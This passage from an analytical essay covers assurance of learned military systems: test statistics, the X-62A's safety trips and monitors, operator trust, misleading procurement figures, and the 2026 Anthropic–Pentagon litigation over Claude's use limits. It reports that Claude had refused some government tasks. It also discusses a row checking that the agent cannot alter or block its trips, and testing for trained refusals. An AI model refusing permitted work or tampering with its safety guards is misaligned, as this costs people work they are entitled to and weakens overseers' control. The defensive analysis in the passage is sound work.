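Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that, without such prior confidence, the chance of getting through even another $n$ hours is about 50%. A modest amount of testing therefore supports much stronger predictions when the design has also been examined. Regulators can then start with a small fleet and use each year's experience to support the next year's operation.

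The result depends heavily on the prior confidence. If the engineers are only 50% confident that there are no faults, the guarantee for the next $10n$ hours falls from 96% to about 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can currently justify high confidence in a learned component by studying it, because its developers arrived at its behaviour by experiment and its workings are opaque. Freezing the model doesn't solve this problem, because a frozen model is still opaque.

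### What a software change does to the record

The formula assumes that all $n$ flights tested the same system, but the ACE team changed its software throughout the 21 flights. In the extreme case, where every flight had a new agent, the latest version would have flown only once, and one success rules out only failure rates above 95%.

This is too pessimistic, because successive versions usually have a lot in common. The earlier flights must provide some evidence about the new version, but it is hard to know how much. A retrained network can fail where the previous one succeeded, as Mara's software did, and the number of changed lines or weights is a poor guide to how differently it will behave. Engineers could settle the question by repeating every flight with each new version, but they could not do that overnight.

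Engineers can repeat simulations overnight, and Have Remy's simulated missions number in the billions. Three billion random missions without a failure would be evidence of a failure rate below one in a billion, but only in the simulator, where the air, the sensors and the enemy behave as programmers expected. Most of the remaining risk comes from differences between simulation and flight, which running more simulations doesn't reduce. Have Remy's comparison of the two is valuable because it could show engineers that an agent has begun to behave differently in the air, although a good match at 100 test points can't rule out a rare mismatch.

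The safety trips stayed the same while the agents changed, so more than twenty years of evidence about the trips still counted in 2023.

### An assurance case for a practice dogfight

An assurance case sets out this kind of reasoning by dividing a main claim into smaller ones until each can be supported by evidence. A simplified, hypothetical case for the X-62A might start from Gray's standard that flying an agent in a practice dogfight is no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

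| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The trips disconnect the agent before the aircraft passes a limit | Tests and flights since the late 1990s | An agent that moves the controls more abruptly than earlier experiments did |
| The pilot can recover the aircraft after a trip | Practice trips at the same heights and speeds | A trip during a close pass |
| The limits cover every way the agent could hurt someone | A hazard analysis and minimum distances | A danger to the other jet that nobody considered |
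| The agent can't alter or block the trips | Inspection of the computers and their connections | A software change that links the two systems |

None of these claims is about whether the agent flies well, so engineers could replace it and keep most of the case, although they would have to recheck the first and last rows. The case wouldn't hold for a drone, because the second row depends on having a pilot on board.

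Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach, known as defence in depth, for AI in general. They want designers to trust the learned part as little as possible and to surround it with successively simpler guards, the last of which is ordinary software that engineers can fully understand. On the X-62A, the layers were the agent's training in the rules, then the trips, then the safety pilot. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, but a trip hands the pilot the aircraft at a bad moment, which makes the pilot's layer weaker than it looks. Gray said that after a trip things at first "still look like they're going bad".

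The alternative to guarding the learned part is to make the part itself trustworthy through better training and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their guarded approach needs some of this too, because a guard that has to recognise pedestrians must rely on some learned perception. The approach also reduces performance. Singletary and colleagues note that cautious safety systems can stop an aircraft from finishing its task, and an air force that wants its agents to win will be tempted to loosen the limits.

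### Objections to assurance cases

Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for its Nimrod surveillance aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. A 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had left about 40% of the hazards open. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades.

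Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warns that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them look for ways it could kill someone. This tendency would do the most damage in the third row of the table, because people can easily write "we considered all hazards" without noticing that one is missing.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is to have people challenge the case and search for anything that could defeat it. That helps if the challengers are independent and can delay a flight. Otherwise, filling in the column of possible defeaters may become a formality. Numbers can also make a case look more certain than it is. The 95% in the calculation above is a judgment, and a manufacturer with a deadline has reason to set it too high.

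A self-learning system adds a further difficulty because its safety case would have to cover every version of the system that learning could produce, much like a forward-looking weapons review.

### Learned and learning systems in civil aviation

Civil regulators have mostly avoided this difficulty by starting with models that stay fixed. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a non-binding plan, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a system "learned" if it no longer changes in operation and "learning" if it does. The FAA intends to assure the two kinds differently and to proceed step by step.

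The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers models that developers train beforehand, but not learning during operation. It also left reinforcement learning for later, so it would not have covered the X-62A's agents even if the engineers had stopped them from learning further. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and invited comments until February 2026.

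In both the United States and Europe, a maker can expect to have to justify a frozen model under methods that are still being developed. If it retrains the model, it will ordinarily need approval for the change, as would the maker of a medical device that has no predetermined change control plan. Neither regulator decides which aircraft the US Air Force may fly.

A run-time monitor might eventually let regulators approve a controller that keeps learning. The proof behind Guardrails assumes little about the commands that Guardrails supervises, so it could in principle cover an agent that learns in flight. A regulator could then certify the monitor and the backup and let the agent change. But this would protect people only from dangers that engineers had specified as limits, and only if the backup still worked when the aircraft reached those limits.

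## Training, procurement and contracts as ways to build trust in military AI

A certified monitor can stop a learning aircraft from flying into the ground, but the people who send it on a mission must still judge whether it will do the rest of its job. Several proposals are meant to give them good grounds for that judgment. An operator might practise with a system until she knows its weaknesses, and an army might demand proof of its accuracy before buying it. A supplier might also permit only uses it thinks its model is ready for. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic insisted on such limits, and its dispute with the Pentagon went to court.

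### Trust in a tool and trust in a comrade

In *Trust but Verify* (2018), Heather Roff and David Danks distinguish trust based on predictability from the trust people have in one another. A soldier trusts her rifle because it does the same thing whenever she pulls the trigger. She trusts a comrade because she knows his values, beliefs and dispositions well enough to guess what he will do in a situation new to them both.

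Roff and Danks think predictability is enough for trust in simple weapons. An autonomous weapon that responds to changing conditions won't be predictable in the same way, so they argue that soldiers need something closer to the trust they have in a comrade. Armed forces currently give soldiers little chance to develop this trust. If an army buys a finished weapon and gives its operators a two-week course on the controls, they learn how to launch it but not how it tends to behave when a road is blocked or a signal drops out.

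*What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British training aid made with the defence laboratory Dstl, describes the difficult weapons as ones that learn and change their behaviour. Roff and Danks, in their slides for the talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, separate the ability to plan from the ability to learn and focus on weapons that plan beyond an immediate goal. A locked weapon, which no longer learns, could therefore still surprise its operators through its planning. If its planner always chooses the shortest route, for example, it may drive through a village when the main road is blocked. Operators can discover this in exercises, and their findings will remain valid as long as the weapon stays locked.

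The argument assumes only that a weapon has dispositions, not values and beliefs, which would be odd to attribute to it. A more serious objection is that trust may be the wrong aim. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, points out that developers talk about trust, which accepts some uncertainty about what a system will do, while lawyers usually ask whether people can control it. An operator who knows how a weapon tends to behave may still be unable to stop it.

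Roff and Danks propose training operators to understand how a weapon reaches its decisions, designing weapons whose behaviour people can follow, and evaluating those weapons throughout their service. According to the training aid, Britain's 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence, JSP 936, takes up all three proposals. For example, it requires suitably qualified staff. This requirement is sensible, but staff can meet it without ever having seen the particular weapon fail.

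### Operators as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) wants operators to get to know the particular system they work with. He compares them to the handlers of combat assault dogs. A handler can't see into the dog's mind, but after long practice can sense when it is likely to misbehave. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals act as they do. Wood concludes that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency.

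His proposal follows a system through its life:

- **Design.** Developers can make it easier for handlers to follow and check what the system does, but handlers don't need to know exactly how it works.
- **Training.** The future handlers are there while developers train the system. They learn what data it is trained on and what mistakes it makes, and they try to trick or break it.
- **Deployment.** Officers give the orders, but the handler judges whether the system can lawfully carry them out in that place, and must halt a strike if it would put civilians at too much risk. The handler answers for what the system does.
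- **After a mission.** Handlers help technicians to find faults, and have some say in any retraining.

This would help meet the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because the person who knows how the system fails would also know that she has to answer for it. At the depot, the engineers knew how the system failed, but it was the captain who was aware of having to answer for it.

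The weakest part of Wood's proposal is that he wants handlers to rely on "gut feelings" when there is no time to check. He gives no measurements of how well such feelings predict an AI's errors. A frightened dog shows its fear, but Wood notes that AI systems fail for other reasons, such as jamming or poisoned training data, and these may give no visible warning. Without a warning, the handler would have to learn from failures she has seen. If a system fails in 2% of exercises, she needs 149 exercises to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (the calculation is the same as for the X-62A's flights). At ten exercises a day, this takes three working weeks.

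One objection is that an updated system is no longer the one the handler came to know. A dog changes too, but slowly and while it is with its handler. If the developer releases a new version every week, the handler completes 50 exercises with each version, which gives her only a 64% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Engineers sometimes updated the X-62A's agents within hours, so nobody could have become familiar with them in this way.

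Copying is less of a problem than it seems, because identical copies of a locked model respond to the same input in the same way. A handler who knows one copy largely knows them all, which isn't true of dogs. Wood uses this to address his worry that soldiers will become too attached to their machines, citing a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing a handler with a program that the army can load into one vehicle after another, so that losing a vehicle doesn't mean losing the partner. But if each copy keeps learning separately, a handler knows only the copy she has worked with.

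Copies of a program also fail together. If 100 dogs each have an independent 1% chance of attacking the wrong person on a mission, an average of one per mission will do so, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. If 100 drones instead share a software fault that makes them all attack the wrong person under some condition that occurs on 1% of missions, the average is the same, but every failure involves all 100 drones. Wood acknowledges that failures can spread through networked systems and therefore wants closer human supervision.

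Handlers could cope with updates to an AI system if they had time to test each new version and the right to refuse it. Giving them "some say" in retraining is not enough. They would also need access to the developer's training process, which the developer may regard as a trade secret. An army has to secure all of this in the contract before it pays.

### An accuracy of 85 per cent

An army that buys a finished system usually has to rely on the maker's performance figures. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) examines how those figures can mislead. It uses "probability hacking", or p-hacking, to mean adjusting the data or the performance measure until a system looks accurate enough, and illustrates this with two invented cases about defence against drones.

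In one example, a start-up wins a public tender because its radar software performs best in both cities and countryside. Without meaning to deceive anyone, the start-up hasn't mentioned that all its data came from fixed-wing drones. A security officer then uses the software to protect a large event. When attackers send a drone with rotors, the radar misses it.

The other case takes place in a war in which NATO members are defending an ally. The military has bought a radar system that was required to detect small drones with at least 85% accuracy. When it later asks the manufacturer how the model was developed and tested, the manufacturer refuses to say, citing trade secrets. The data came only from clear, dry weather, and an employee manipulated them to meet the accuracy requirement. A hailstorm makes the system trigger too early. The commander responds at once and has no time to reload,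 and the attackers destroy the base.

A figure can mislead even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose a detector's true accuracy is 80% and the manufacturer tests it on 100 drone flights. It has about a 13% chance of getting 85 or more right by luck. If the manufacturer runs ten such tests and reports only the best, the chance of passing rises to

$$1-(1-0.1285)^{10}\approx 75\%.$$

Testing only in clear weather causes a different error. If the detector is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 50% in storms, the test would give 90%, but the average at a base with storms on a quarter of its days would be 80%. During a storm, the commander needs to know that the detector is right only 50% of the time.

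A court may later have to decide whether the commander was right to act on the system's warning. Janssens and Middeldorp fear that the court will blame her for an error that began with the manufacturer, because p-hacking is very hard to detect afterwards. If the court judges her by what she could reasonably have known, an official figure of 85% should help her. But to show why the system failed, she would need the manufacturer's records, and she may not know there is anything to look for. Janssens and Middeldorp hold governments and coalitions responsible for preventing this, since a commander can't renegotiate a contract during an attack.

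The method begins well before the purchase. The buyer works out which defensive task existing equipment can't do, such as spotting a small drone flying low over a cluttered background, and why machine learning would do it better. Engineers, lawyers and military staff then place the proposed system in a detailed scenario that includes the weather, landscape, threat and legal basis for using force. They derive requirements from the scenario, check them, and write them into procurement rules and standards.

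The most important requirement is preregistration. The maker has to record its research design in advance, including which data it chose, what errors they may contain and how it prepared them. It must also record later updates. The civil authority would have learned that the start-up had no data on drones with rotors if someone had read this record.

Preregistration alone wouldn't stop a dishonest employee from manipulating the data, so the army also needs to run its own test on data the manufacturer has never seen, preferably including some recorded in hail. Janssens and Middeldorp go too far when they say that a commander must be able to trust the outputs "blindly" because she can't check them in real time. Even without checking every detection, she can know which conditions the tests covered. If she had known that nobody had tested the radar in hail, she might have held back one shot.

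They also advise against requiring proof early in development that a system can distinguish military from civilian objects, because whether it can depends on the context, and the requirement can stop useful projects. This advice is reasonable for a radar that only detects drones. If the system also decides what to shoot at, someone has to set a date by which it must pass such a test.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching legal conditions to the AI system itself. Each system would be entered in a register and tied to one or more legally responsible persons, who could revoke its authority. Software would check the system's actions against machine-readable contracts and laws as it acts. For defence, the paper discusses an "Accountable Officer" and a machine-readable mission plan. It also rejects unpredictability as an excuse, arguing that the legal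 test is whether a kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it would happen, and that an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. Matthias had argued the opposite about blame. The register would make it much easier to find out who is legally responsible for an attack, but the software would have as much trouble as a run-time monitor in enforcing a rule against attacking civilians.

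### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, warning that he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal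 agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

The Pentagon's main argument is about authority. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Trump said that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the people he appoints. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, made a practical argument on CNBC in November. He said that weapons developers are part of the Pentagon's supply chain, so a model they can't use for their work is a risk to that chain (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He described Anthropic's terms as excluding battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two limits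 in the court's account, though he may have had other terms in mind.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that a supplier of essential software creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Limits on use do need interpreting. For example, a gun that shoots down unmanned drones without human approval is autonomous, but people could disagree about whether it is lethal. An officer planning the defence of a base needs to know the answer before an attack, and has good reason not to want the supplier to decide it.

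Anthropic's argument about weapons mainly concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, rather than from second-guessing the military's expertise. In public he accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

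Anthropic's limit on surveillance was only partly about reliability. Anthropic thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better accuracy would not answer that second objection and might strengthen it.

### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and each court ruled on one of them.

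| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on risks from an "adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, on risks from "any person" |
| Anthropic's limits on Claude | Not a supply chain risk under this law | A form of "manipulation", whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
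| Procedural errors | Not harmless | Harmless |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, two votes to one |

In the California case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic would have a back door into Claude after the Pentagon installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. According to the court, the government's remaining reason was a lack of trust in Anthropic. The government argued that it could not trust the company to ensure the integrity of its models, and a four-page memorandum included a complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In Roff and Danks's terms, the Pentagon distrusted the people who made Claude but didn't claim that the model was less predictable than its rivals.

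The court thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The Pentagon had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before calling Anthropic a risk, and kept negotiating with the company afterwards. The judge found unlawful retaliation, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk without needing to find sabotage. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks "manipulates" how it works, and that the supplier's motive doesn't matter under this law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates and on past cases in which Claude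 had refused government tasks, though Anthropic had since resolved those cases. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s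 Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. The court had not decided by 20 November, when he wrote. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. The California injunction still blocks the other designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

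### Who decides that a model is reliable enough

Neither case depended on whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. Anthropic knows how it trained the model and where it has seen the model fail, but it can't directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and it knows less than the military about the conditions of a particular operation. The Pentagon knows those conditions, can test the model on secret data and answers to Congress, but it knows much less about how the model was made. It also has a war to fight, which gives it a reason to want the question of reliability answered quickly, and perhaps to want a particular answer.

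The Pentagon and Anthropic could have agreed on a test. For a given task, the Pentagon would set the highest error rate it could accept, Anthropic would suggest cases in which Claude was likely to fail, and independent testers would run trials that included them. The limit on using Claude for that task would end when a version passed. Much of the argument about weapons would then depend on evidence, though the two sides could still disagree about which error rate is acceptable. The test would do little to resolve the argument about surveillance, which legislators are better placed to settle than a supplier or a defence ministry.

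If the government and the company still disagreed after the test, it seems reasonable that the government should decide what its forces use and the company what it sells. Otherwise a company could veto lawful operations, or a government could make engineers supply a weapon that they expect to kill the wrong people. The Pentagon could object that this works only while other suppliers are willing. If every capable company imposed the same limit, they would in effect be setting military policy. Anthropic could object that a company has little freedom to refuse one use if refusing can lose it all its other defence business. The narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is easier to defend on this point than Hegseth's original ban, which also covered contractors' dealings with Anthropic that were unrelated to the military.

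The Pentagon's worry about updates is similar to the handler's, and has a similar remedy. If the Pentagon installed only versions it had already tested, no supplier could change a model in the middle of an operation. The accepted version might still refuse some tasks because Anthropic had trained it to. The Pentagon could check for such refusals in the same tests by giving the model several thousand realistic tasks and counting how many it declined.
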